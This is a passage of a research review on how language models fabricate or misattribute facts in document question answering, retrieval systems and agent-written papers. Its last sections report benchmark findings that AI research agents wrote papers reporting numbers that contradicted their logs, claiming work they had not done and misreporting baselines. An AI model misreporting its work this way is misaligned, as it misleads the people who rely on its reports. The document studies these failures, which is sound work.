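The database also serves as the answer key. If it records a rent of $4,200 for a lease, the program can generate a question about the rent and compare the reply with $4,200, so no human or model has to judge the answer. The program can also generate new documents with new names for every test, so no model can have memorised them.

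Because the database also records what each document leaves out, the program can generate questions that have no answer. Some are about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, with a name drawn from the same pool as the names that do appear. Others are about a detail missing from an existing document, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause. The only correct reply is "unknown", "not applicable" or an equivalent.

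RIKER separately scores how well a model finds facts that are in a document and how often it fails to decline unanswerable questions. The first score is the share of questions about a single document that the model answers correctly. The second, which Roig calls "fabrication", is the share of unanswerable questions that it answers wrongly.

RIKER uses "fabrication" more narrowly than the word suggests. If a lease gives a rent of $4,200 and a model answers $5,000, RIKER counts a failure to find a fact, even if $5,000 appears nowhere in the documents. It does count fabrication if the model copies a pet deposit from a neighbouring lease to one that has none, although that number is misattributed rather than invented.

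### Thirty-five models and three lengths of input

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran the test on 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Roig varied the context length, the amount of text a model receives at once, measured in tokens. All 35 models took a test of about 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. The 26 models that could accept 128,000 tokens also took a test of that length, and 11 took one of 200,000. Roig ran each model at four settings of temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, and repeated every test eight times. The study processed 172 billion tokens in total.

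The table shows the lowest fabrication rate that some of the models reached at each length.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 30.62% | Not tested |
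| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | Not tested |

With inputs of 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 invented answers to unanswerable questions least often of the 35 models. Five other strong models did so 5 to 7 per cent of the time, and the median rate was about 25 per cent. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested had a rate of at least 10 per cent. That test excluded GLM 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, which were among the best at declining but don't accept inputs that long.

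These are best-case figures, because Roig took each model's lowest rate across all temperatures and types of computer. The percentages at 32,000 tokens are consistent with 126 unanswerable questions each asked eight times, in which case 1.19 per cent would be 12 wrong answers out of 1,008. At a temperature of zero, GLM 4.5's rate was 1.6 per cent on one type of computer and 1.9 per cent on another.

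Model size did not reliably predict how often a model fabricated answers. The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters fabricated less often than the one with 70 billion (40 against 50 per cent), and the one with 405 billion still had a rate of 27 per cent. Roig suspects that developers have to train models specifically to decline to answer. That fits the argument that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but the study only compared finished models and didn't test the effect of training.

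Most models did worse with longer inputs, but by very different amounts. GLM 4.6 went from one of the best to inventing answers to more than two thirds of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen3 Next lost only about three points. Length may not be the only cause. In the 2025 study, the short collection had 110 documents and the longest had 637, so the longer input also contained far more similar names and amounts to confuse with the missing one. A single long paper might be easier than hundreds of short documents of the same total length.

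### What temperature did

The temperature, *T*, adjusts the probabilities of the possible next tokens before the model picks one. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the original probability of token *i*, the adjusted one is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose a model at a temperature of 1 picks "four" 60 per cent of the time and "eight" 40 per cent. At 0.4 it picks "four" 73 per cent of the time, and at zero it always does. Many people therefore set the temperature to zero for factual work. This makes answers more repeatable, but if "four" is a guess, the model will make the same guess every time.

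Roig's case against a temperature of zero as a general rule relies on a count that is no evidence that raising the temperature reduces fabrication, and if anything slightly favours zero. One of the higher temperatures gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and computer. But the study compared three higher temperatures with zero, so if temperature made no difference, one of the three would have the lowest rate in about 68 combinations by chance. The effect was small in any case. DeepSeek V3.1's rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 7.7 per cent at zero to 9.8 per cent at 1, far less than the differences between models.

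Temperature zero did have one clear disadvantage. Some models got stuck repeating themselves until they ran out of space, though a reader will at least notice this failure. With 128,000 tokens of input, it happened in 14 per cent of the smallest Llama 3.1 model's answers at temperature zero and in 2 per cent at temperature 1.

### Good at finding facts, bad at declining

A model can be good at finding facts and still invent them. In Roig's 2025 study, DeepSeek-V3 answered 88.3 per cent of the single-document questions correctly at 128,000 tokens, yet fabricated answers to 30.4 per cent of the unanswerable ones. The clearest comparison comes from the 2026 study, where two models had almost the same score for finding facts at 32,000 tokens:

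| Model | Facts found | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 Air | 91.47% | 3.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.18% | 49.50% |

These two models would score about the same on a test made only of answerable questions. If their scores carried over to the earlier example of 1,000 papers, 240 of which name a GPU, GLM 4.5 Air would find about 220 of the GPUs and Llama 3.1 70B about 216. On the other 760 papers, GLM would invent about 26 answers and Llama about 376.

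Finding facts in a document seems necessary, but not sufficient, for declining to answer when the document lacks the answer. All seven models with fabrication rates below 10 per cent also found more than 91 per cent of the facts. A model that overlooks half of what is in a document has little basis for judging what is missing.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9 per cent in the 2025 study's shortest test, which had only about 11 unanswerable questions, and 7.04 per cent in the 2026 study. DeepSeek V3.1's results are harder to explain. At 128,000 tokens, its rate was 17.3 per cent in an expanded test with 600 unanswerable questions, but between 7 and 10 per cent a few months later. The software that runs a model may be part of the reason. In the 2026 study, DeepSeek V3.1's rate at 32,000 tokens was 6 per cent on one type of computer and 14 per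 cent on another, and Roig suspects that the two used different versions of that software. Such differences are too small to explain the contrast between GLM and Llama, but a gap of a few points may not reflect a real difference between two models.

### From leases to research papers

Roig warns in the 2025 study that the results may not carry over to scientific literature. The documents are synthetic and lack the garbled tables and contradictory numbers found in real papers. Roig tested only open-weight models released before 2026, and none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Kamiwaza AI has a commercial interest in how businesses use AI on their documents, although none of the tested models is its own.

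A question about an unreported GPU resembles the one about the pet deposit, because the document exists and only the detail is missing. Roig reports a single fabrication rate for such questions and those about people and companies that don't exist. A missing detail may be harder to recognise than a nonexistent name, because a search for the name finds nothing, whereas a paper that doesn't name its GPUs may still discuss training time, memory and other people's hardware. A model's training may well also make A100s a likely answer for a paper, while it suggests no particular rent for a made-up lease.

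The comparison is more favourable on length. The median paper in a set of 465 AI papers described below had about 4,400 words, so a question about one paper is closer to the 32,000-token test than to the longer ones. Twenty papers uploaded at once are nearer to 128,000 tokens.

### Unanswerable questions about real papers

The questions in *Can Multimodal Foundation Models Understand Schematic Diagrams?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) are closer to those people actually ask about papers. Researchers wrote 1,500 questions about the 465 papers after seeing only the abstract, the introduction and a diagram of the method. When they checked the full papers, they found no answer to 398 of the questions. Like many questions about hardware, these are unanswerable because the paper omits something a reader would reasonably expect it to mention.

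Each model received the diagram, the question and the paper's main sections. GPT-4.1 graded the answers.

| | Questions about implementation | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| o4-mini | 84.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4% | 88.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 23.8% | 93.3% |

OpenAI's o4-mini matched the experts on implementation but handled only a third of the unanswerable questions correctly. Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, handled 93.3 per cent of the unanswerable questions correctly but fell short of the experts on implementation. Its high score means little if it also fails most questions that have answers. *AbstentionBench*, whose tests include questions about research papers, states in its subtitle that reasoning models "fail on unanswerable questions". The result for o4-mini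 fits this, but GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, did just as badly. The questions put to these three models concern parts of a diagram rather than hardware, and the human scores come from two doctoral students and a sample of 50 questions.

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested newer models. Its unanswerable questions contain a false premise or ask about something the supplied paper doesn't address, such as the placebo group in a study that had none. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.870, GPT-5.4 0.783 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.739. The lowest of the eight models, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.478.

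A model passes if it declines to answer or if every passage it quotes is really in the paper, so these scores don't show that Claude invented answers to 26 per cent of the questions. An answer with an invented GPU count would pass if the sentence quoted beside it was genuine, while a correct answer with one inaccurate quotation would fail. An earlier, stricter rule gave scores about 65 points lower for the same behaviour. The sample was also small. The scores are consistent with a total of 23 such questions, so only three separate Gemini from Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the questions, and a Gemini model graded the answers for accuracy. All eight models averaged at least 4.4 out of 5 for accuracy on the unanswerable questions, which suggests that outright invention was uncommon.

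Developers have also tested what happens when the source is missing altogether. *Introducing GPT-5* describes a test in which OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. OpenAI's older model o3 still gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of test results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided inventing content for 93.8 per cent of prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. These are large improvements, though a missing chart is easier to notice than a sentence missing from an otherwise complete paper.

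### Recognising a gap and reporting it

A model may detect that something is missing and still not state this clearly. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested six recent systems on 40 research questions that nobody had studied. When asked separately whether earlier work had studied each question, one system, Astra, correctly answered no for 98 per cent of them, but it stated this plainly in only 8 per cent of its normal answers. The systems tended to acknowledge that a question was open while describing related work as having already covered most of it.

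Those questions concern a whole body of research, so the result may not hold for a detail in one paper. If it does, a model should answer "Does the paper name its GPUs?" more reliably than "Which GPUs did the authors use?", so the yes-or-no question would be worth asking first. Coakley and colleagues' prompt asked something close to that question.

A model, particularly a small one, can also be wrong when it says that a paper doesn't report something. Sharma (2026), in *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, used a model with 4 billion parameters to look for twenty settings in papers on materials simulations. The model had to quote a sentence for every setting it found, and a program rejected any quotation that wasn't in the paper. Sharma compared a sample of the results with an expert's reading and found that the model was correct for 95.7 per cent of the settings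 it marked as reported, but for at most 47 per cent of those it marked as not reported.

The program could check a quotation but not a claim that a paper contained nothing to quote. By the model's count, only 19 of 57 studies gave every setting needed to repeat the calculation. The true number is probably higher, because the model overlooked about a third of the settings the studies did report.

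## Errors that remain after retrieval in cardiology guideline answers

A model can read one paper in full, but answering a question about hundreds of papers requires software that first selects the relevant passages. This retrieval has five steps, and any of them can lose an experimental detail or misattribute it.

### Where retrieval loses a detail

The software first splits each document into passages. *Publishing FAIR and Machine-actionable Reviews in Materials Science* (2026) describes a system that cuts review articles into passages of 8,000 characters with no overlap, so a passage can end in the middle of a long table. If a cut falls just below the headings of the Alder paper's full results table, the next passage contains "Birch, 70.6, 68.9, 67.1, 78.5" with nothing to show which number is test accuracy on North. If nobody loaded an appendix into the collection, the software can't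 retrieve any hardware details in it.

The software then ranks the passages, either by the words they share with the question (keyword search) or by similarity of meaning (embedding search). Embedding search turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning, and ranks a passage higher the closer its list is to the question's. Both methods can pick the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) reports that contracts are worded so similarly that retrieval often returns text from the wrong agreement. Descriptions of experiments are formulaic too, so a question about Alder's hardware could bring up another paper's "we trained on eight A100s". *HiKEY* (2026) points out that once the software has picked a wrong document, further passages from it reinforce the mistake.

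Retrieval gives the model only the top few passages. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) uses questions written from a wiki about the video game Minecraft, with five passages retrieved for each. For 9 per cent of the answerable questions, those five didn't include the passage the question was based on. A question about a baseline may need two passages from different parts of a paper, one with Birch's score and one stating where the score came from.

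Next, the model writes an answer using the passages and information from its training. A passage can describe the right experiment but lack the value needed for the answer. For example, "We ran all methods on the same machine" is relevant to a question about GPUs but doesn't answer it.

Finally, the system attaches a citation, which may point to a relevant paper that doesn't support the claim. Michaels and Johnson (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the text of ten papers for each scientific question. About nine in ten of GPT-5.5's citations, and all of Claude's, went to papers that the test's organisers considered relevant. But an automatic judge found support in the cited papers for only 42 per cent of GPT-5.5's claims and 53 per cent of Claude's. Nobody calibrated the judge against human ratings, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

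### An audit of answers about heart guidelines

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, studied answers about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines, which contain many numerical thresholds and graded recommendations. The researchers prepared 160 questions, 100 about individual patients and 60 about facts, and a practising doctor approved them all.

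GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences, because the researchers wanted its errors to occur naturally. They used retrieval only afterwards, to check the answers. The study therefore shows which errors a checker with access to the guidelines catches and which it misses, but not how much better GPT-5.4 would have answered with the same access.

GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, checked each answer by first splitting it into single claims. The software retrieved five passages for each claim about the guidelines, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, and the cycle could repeat up to three times.

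The researchers compared four variants that differed only in retrieval. The coarse variant kept each table of recommendations as one passage, which produced 525 passages. The fine variant put each recommendation in its own passage with its strength and level of evidence, which produced 1,035. The other two also used the fine passages, but one searched only the relevant guideline and the other searched only the relevant section of it.

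| Variant | Flags in the first check | True hallucinations | Share of flags that were right | Distinct errors caught, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Fine passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Fine, relevant guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Fine, relevant section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 47 |

Finer passages caught more errors but also produced more false alarms. Restricting the search to a section gave the best results, but its six-point lead over the coarse variant could be chance because the samples were so small. The section-restricted search also had an advantage, because the researchers knew which section each question came from. People asking about a paper can usually name it, but they may not know which section has the answer.

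### What the 606 flags turned out to be

The researchers ran each variant three times. The first check raised 606 flags across these runs, and they reviewed all of them by hand.

| What they found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicts the guideline (true hallucination) | 284 | 46.9% |
| The claim agrees with the guideline (checker's error) | 235 | 38.8% |
| The claim is correct according to another source, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
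| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

The checker reported about twice as many hallucinations as there were. The problem in the last row probably also occurs with research papers, since a preprint and the published version may report different scores.

False alarms also introduced errors, because the system rewrote every claim the checker refuted. The researchers grouped repeated flags into 160 distinct claims. Rewriting introduced a new error into 19 of these, 15 of which had been correct. The checker still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 49 were wrong, and rewriting had introduced 17 of those errors.

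The count of 235 checker errors is less reliable than the count of 284 hallucinations, because the doctor reviewed every claim that the researchers thought was a hallucination but apparently not those they attributed to checker error. When GPT-5.4 checked the same claims against the same passages, it also marked 113 of the 235 as refuted. Either the checker and GPT-5.4 were both mistaken about all 113, or some of those claims were wrong.

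### Mostly near misses

The doctor confirmed 59 distinct claims as hallucinations.

| Type of error | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or shifted numerical threshold | 25 | 42.4% |
| Wrong strength or logic of a recommendation | 14 | 23.7% |
| Wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence | 8 | 13.6% |
| Wrong group of patients | 6 | 10.2% |
| Invented attribution | 6 | 10.2% |

In an error of strength, the model changes "should be considered" to "is recommended". In an invented attribution, it cites a place in the guideline for something that isn't there.

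Inventions are rare in this list partly because a claim counted as a hallucination only if it contradicted the guideline. If a model invents something the guideline never mentions, the checker should find the claim unverifiable, and the system leaves unverifiable claims in the answer. Similarly, if a model answered that the experiments in the Alder paper used eight A100s, no passage would contradict the claim and it would remain.

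The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted as supported, without seeing its verdicts. Five were wrong, and all five were near misses. Two, in different answers, gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. From this sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2 per cent of the 14,274 accepted claims were wrong, or about 450, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. The checker may therefore have missed more errors than the 284 it caught.

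This affects the study's main result, that only 32 of 1,920 final answers (1.7 per cent) contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors in claims the checker was still refuting at the end, so it leaves out every error the checker accepted. If the estimated 450 accepted errors were each in a different answer, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain one. The estimate of 450 is based on only five wrong claims, but 1.7 per cent is almost certainly too low.

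### Why altered values survive

A claim containing 175 is about as similar to the guideline's sentence as one containing 170, so retrieval can find the right passage for either. The checker then has to detect a one-digit difference in a passage that otherwise agrees with the claim. Masimov and colleagues suspect that many wrong values are real ones the model memorized from an older guideline, a neighbouring threshold or a similar group of patients. If retrieval returns the passage that such a value came from, the passage may seem to support the claim.

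A simple program can compare numbers more reliably than a model, and Masimov and colleagues think one that compared numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors the doctor found. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a database of solar-cell experiments that already uses a similar check. The software searches the original PDF for every value a model extracts and removes any it can't find. It accepts 21.3 per cent if the paper has "21.3", "0.213" or the rounded "21%". But if a model changed 21.3 to 21.4, the wrong value would also pass if "21%" appeared anywhere in the paper. The software also accepts a misattributed value, as long as the number appears in the paper.

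Models can get guideline thresholds nearly right more easily than details of an experiment, because textbooks, websites and earlier editions repeat the official thresholds or something close to them. Most GPU counts are not repeated in this way. The researchers also entered the guidelines' tables and figures by hand and checked them against the originals, which avoided the garbled tables that are a problem when retrieving from research papers. Answers about experiments probably contain more inventions and fewer near misses than these guideline answers did.

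### When several variants agree

The more variants flagged a claim, the more likely it was to be an actual hallucination, but the pattern is clear only for claims flagged by the largest number of variants.

| Variants that flagged the claim | Distinct claims | True hallucinations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 13 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 35 | 8 | 22.9% |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 35.0% |
| 4 | 55 | 31 | 56.4% |

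Each variant could give the checker different passages for the same claim. A false alarm may come from a passage that only one variant retrieved, such as a threshold for another group of patients. A claim that contradicts the guideline should be flagged whenever the checker receives the relevant text. However, all four variants used the same checker and shared many passages, so the checker could easily repeat a mistake across variants. Of the 55 claims flagged under all four variants, 18 were flagged in error.

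About half of the claims with three or more flags were errors, compared with 37 per cent of all 160 claims, but ignoring claims with fewer flags would miss 21 of the 59 errors.

Repeating the whole process also helped. A single run flagged 36 to 41 per cent of the 59 errors, while three runs together flagged 71 to 80 per cent. Part of the gain may be due to changes in the answers rather than an unreliable checker. GPT-5.4 apparently wrote a new answer for each run, and the study counted a run as a miss even if the new answer got the threshold right.

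Disagreement between two models was also a useful warning. When GPT-5.4 re-judged 300 of the accepted claims, it disputed 11, and the doctor found 3 of those wrong. The doctor also reviewed 89 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 didn't dispute and found 2 wrong. A person with time to check only a few claims should start with the disputed ones.

### Scoring the question before answering

The cardiology system looked for errors after the model had written its answer. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes RA-FSM, a photonics (the technology of light) research assistant that estimates whether it can answer a question before answering it. A model scores the question 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. If the score is below 0.75, the system splits the question into two or three parts, searches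 for more material and scores each part again. After five unsuccessful rounds, it tells the user that it couldn't reach high confidence. The answer may cite only passages that the system retrieved during the session.

The prompt asks whether the model can answer using both the retrieved text and its own knowledge, so a high score for a GPU question might reflect only the model's confidence that it can recall the GPUs.

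RA-FSM also copies reported figures, such as a device's bandwidth, into a separate table with standardised units and a link to the paper. In principle, this suits experimental details well because a lookup returns the same stored number every time, but the table's accuracy depends on the extraction. Fixed rules first collect the figures a paper states explicitly. A model then reads an excerpt and infers missing figures, which could later be mistaken for reported ones. If a paper is behind a paywall, the system stores only the abstract until someone uploads the rest, and abstracts rarely mention hardware.

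Bhavsar and colleagues tested the whole system on 60 photonics questions but didn't test the table separately. According to an automatic judge, 85 per cent of RA-FSM's answers matched the meaning of the reference answer, compared with 77 per cent for a single call to an ordinary GPT model. RA-FSM contradicted the reference in 3 per cent of its answers and the ordinary model in 20 per cent. RA-FSM took 55 seconds per question, compared with 16 for the ordinary model, and cost almost three times as much.

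The confidence score contributed less than these results suggest. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system would decline 17 of the 60 questions. The published percentages imply that 38 of the 43 answers above the cut-off and 13 of the 17 below it were right. Declining those 17 questions would have prevented four wrong answers but also withheld 13 right ones. Every question had a reference answer, so the test can't show whether RA-FSM declines when the information doesn't exist.

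Bhavsar and colleagues acknowledge that the raw confidence scores were often too high and report an average gap of 33 points between confidence and accuracy. If 85 per cent of the answers were right, overconfidence can't explain a gap that large, because even complete confidence would be only 15 points too high. They may have used a different measure of accuracy for this comparison, such as how well the citations matched a reference list.

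Experts compared the systems on only six questions, and at least some of the experts were the researchers' colleagues. They gave RA-FSM an average score of 4.2 and the ordinary model 3.8. Both scored 4.3 for correctness. RA-FSM's lead came from its use of evidence, where it scored 4.2 and the ordinary model scored 1.3.

### Relevant passages that lack the answer

Roig's tests showed that models invent missing details even when given whole documents. With retrieval, the answer may also exist but not reach the model. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) separated whether the passages contain enough to answer the question from whether the model uses them well. Large models of the time, such as GPT-4o, did well with sufficient passages but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when the passages didn't contain enough.

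Smaller models still answer questions when the retrieved documents lack the answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases, but the models still answered 40 to 99 per cent of these questions. They then built a separate program that judges the passages before the model sees them. Used as a gate, it lowered the average rate of answering without enough evidence from 64 to 51 per cent, but it also lowered the share of answerable questions that the models answered from 86 to 78 per cent.

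The strongest recent result comes from DeclineCraft, which tested 27 models in October 2026. Its retrieval collection contains the Minecraft wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and its 300 unanswerable questions concern features that the wiki documented later. One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The retrieved pages are relevant because they list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, but they don't contain the answer. Models may also use what they learned in training, but a separate check found no sign that they had learned the later pages.

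The correct answer is that the information is missing. One model gave this answer, while another answered that copper horse armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 points. Thakur and colleagues count such denials as errors, because the model has no information about what the game has added since. The equivalent mistake about a paper would be to answer that an experiment used no GPUs when the passages don't mention any.

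| Retrieval | Admitted the gap | Denied that the item exists | Gave an answer | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 32.4% | About 50% | 24.3% |
| Five passages | 56.4% | 13.8% | About 30% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 17.5% | About 36% | 69.3% |

Retrieving five passages made the model much better at both answering and declining. Letting it search again when it judged the passages insufficient undid part of the improvement in declining and raised accuracy by less than a point. The amount of text may be one reason, since doubling the passages to ten without a second search also made the model less likely to admit that the answer was missing. More text offers more material that resembles an answer. In one case, a model correctly declined at first, then searched again and answered a question about an unfamiliar creature with facts about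 a similar one. A second search for Alder's GPUs could similarly return Birch's.

Performance varied widely between models, and neither larger nor newer ones were reliably better. With five passages, Gemma 4 31B responded that the information was missing for 83 per cent of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 96 per cent of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next gave that response for only 13 per cent of the unanswerable questions, although a model of the same name was among the best at declining in Roig's tests. Qwen3-Next often responded that the item did not exist. Roig's questions also concerned documents that were the model's only possible source for the answers.

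Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, found that a first search had the opposite effect. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5 to 68.8 per cent but lowered correct abstention from 54.7 to 47.7 per cent. The results probably differ because their questions included some that a model can recognise as unanswerable without searching, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" The wording of a question about copper horse armour, or of "Which GPUs did the authors use for Alder?", doesn't show whether it can be answered, so DeclineCraft is the better guide for questions about experimental details.

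DeclineCraft didn't include the GPT-6 models or any of Anthropic's. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested several of the newest models on questions about satellite images, and always offered "insufficient evidence" as an option. When that was the right answer, ten models chose it in at least 30 of 36 attempts. Gemini 3 Flash chose it in only 5, though it had responded that information was missing for 71 per cent of the unanswerable Minecraft questions. Three GPT-6 models also chose "insufficient evidence" in 30 to 43 per cent of their attempts at image-recognition questions that did have an answer, mostly without viewing an image first.

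## Numbers from the wrong run in papers by AI agents

AI agents now run experiments and write papers about them. Unlike the question-answering studies, these papers come with the files behind every number, so anyone can check whether the agent made up a wrong number or copied it from the wrong run. Outsiders usually can't check this when humans wrote the paper. The errors appear in written reports rather than in answers to questions, but a language model that answers questions about such a paper will repeat them even if it reads the paper correctly.

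### Nine agents and fifteen research problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of open research problems. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Nine agents worked on each follow-up. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, ran its own experiments without a time limit and wrote a new paper. The instructions required the numbers in that paper to trace to the agent's logs.

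None of the 135 submissions met all the scientists' conditions, and only 21 passed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. A submission failed the check if it failed a single item. If passing 90 per cent of the items had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed.

Most of the 114 failures had more than one problem. In 90, the paper didn't match the code; in 85, it reported numbers that contradicted the evidence; in 68, it claimed work that the agent hadn't done; and in 15, it misreported the results of a baseline.

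The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also the most successful of the nine agents. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with the scientists' opinions, but they asked the scientists about scientific quality, not whether the numbers were reported honestly. In a later test, Claude Opus 5.5 graded 30 of the submissions again. It passed 12 of them on integrity and GPT-6 Astra passed six, so the figure of 21 depends partly on the judge. Both judges found the fewest problems in the OpenAI agents' papers.

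### Real numbers in the wrong place

That second grading comes from *Beyond fabrication*, in which Mosab Alfaqeeh and three colleagues examined what the failing papers got wrong. They began with the benchmark's 540 judgments, four for each submission. The judge gave a fail in 52 per cent of the judgments on whether the paper matched the code and 38 per cent of those on whether numbers could be traced, but in only 1 per cent of those on hard-coded results. Some of the errors it described were in ordinary experimental details. One paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the training data) where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten runs where the agent had done nine.

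Alfaqeeh and colleagues then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best matches from the agent's result files, and could also open other files.

| Label | What it means | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value belongs to another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
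| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

Of the 53 numbers that lacked support, 47 (89 per cent) were in the files but referred to something else. Easily traced numbers made up a larger share of the sample than of the papers, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 81 per cent. The published rates imply that between a quarter and a third of all numbers of this kind lacked support.

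In one paper, an agent reported a fidelity (how close a quantum state is to the intended one) of 0.9992 for its own method, but that number came from a run of the baseline. Another paper gave an average error of 0.045 for its proposed method, but the matching value was a standard deviation from a different run. A third gave an error of 0.144 for a control experiment, but the files listed that value for the method the control was meant to test.

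The six numbers in the "not found" row may not be invented. Some seem to be quoted from earlier papers, and others look like calculations that the agent did while writing and never saved. A few have no apparent source, but they could also come from unsaved calculations.

The labels are fairly reliable, but both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but only after the first annotator revised four labels that broke the written rules. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 before the revisions and 0.89 afterwards. The first annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five, always towards "wrong source", so the first round of labelling probably missed some misattributed numbers.

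The sample also leaves out whole numbers, because most of them are counts, years or positions in a list. The four-in-five figure therefore covers scores, errors and percentages but not the number of GPUs or runs.

### Why finding the number proves little

Searching the agent's files for a number, like searching a paper, can't show that it was misattributed, because the number is there. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers passed such a search.

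It accepts other kinds of wrong numbers almost as often. The researchers took 1,351 numbers from the papers and shifted each by seven units in its last decimal place, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. About 88 per cent of the shifted numbers still matched something in the files. An agent can produce thousands of results, so a number with two or three digits is likely to appear among them by chance.

This also weakens the four-in-five figure. If an agent invented a score of 0.459, the files would probably contain 0.459 somewhere, and an annotator who found it could label the invented score "wrong source". Something like this may have happened with a paper that reported a multiplier of 1.57 for the extra operations its method needed. The only match in the files was a line recording that one step took 1.57 seconds. An agent seems unlikely to have copied a multiplier from a timer, so it may well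 have invented the number.

The better evidence for misattribution is that many of the matches are plausible mistakes. A standard deviation is often next to a mean in a result file, and a baseline's fidelity has the same label as the new method's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues say only a few numbers match unrelated lines, such as the timer, but they don't count how many fit each pattern. The annotators also didn't treat every chance match as a source. A search finds 50 of the 53 unsupported numbers, so at least three of the six labelled "not found" appear somewhere in the files. Misattribution is probably the more common error, but the exact split is less certain than the 81 per cent figure suggests.

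### Checking the words around the number

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. It uses fixed rules and no language model, so it always gives the same output for the same input.

The checker collects each number in the paper with its context. For a number in the text, the context is the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it is the row label, column heading and caption. The checker then collects every number in the result files and logs, with its labels. It ignores the agent's code and notes, because a number the agent wrote there may not have come from an experiment.

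The next step is to match values. Let *v* be a number in the paper with *d* decimal places, and *u* a number in a result file. They match if *u* rounds to *v*:

$$|u - v| \leq \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 10^{-d}.$$

For a percentage, the checker also tries 100*u*, so 8.04 per cent matches 0.0804. A number with no match is "untraced". The checker ignores matches in large blocks of raw data because a paper's main results rarely come from there.

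For the remaining matches, the checker compares words. If *C* is the set of words in the number's context and *E* the set of words in the labels and file name of the matching entry, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}.$$

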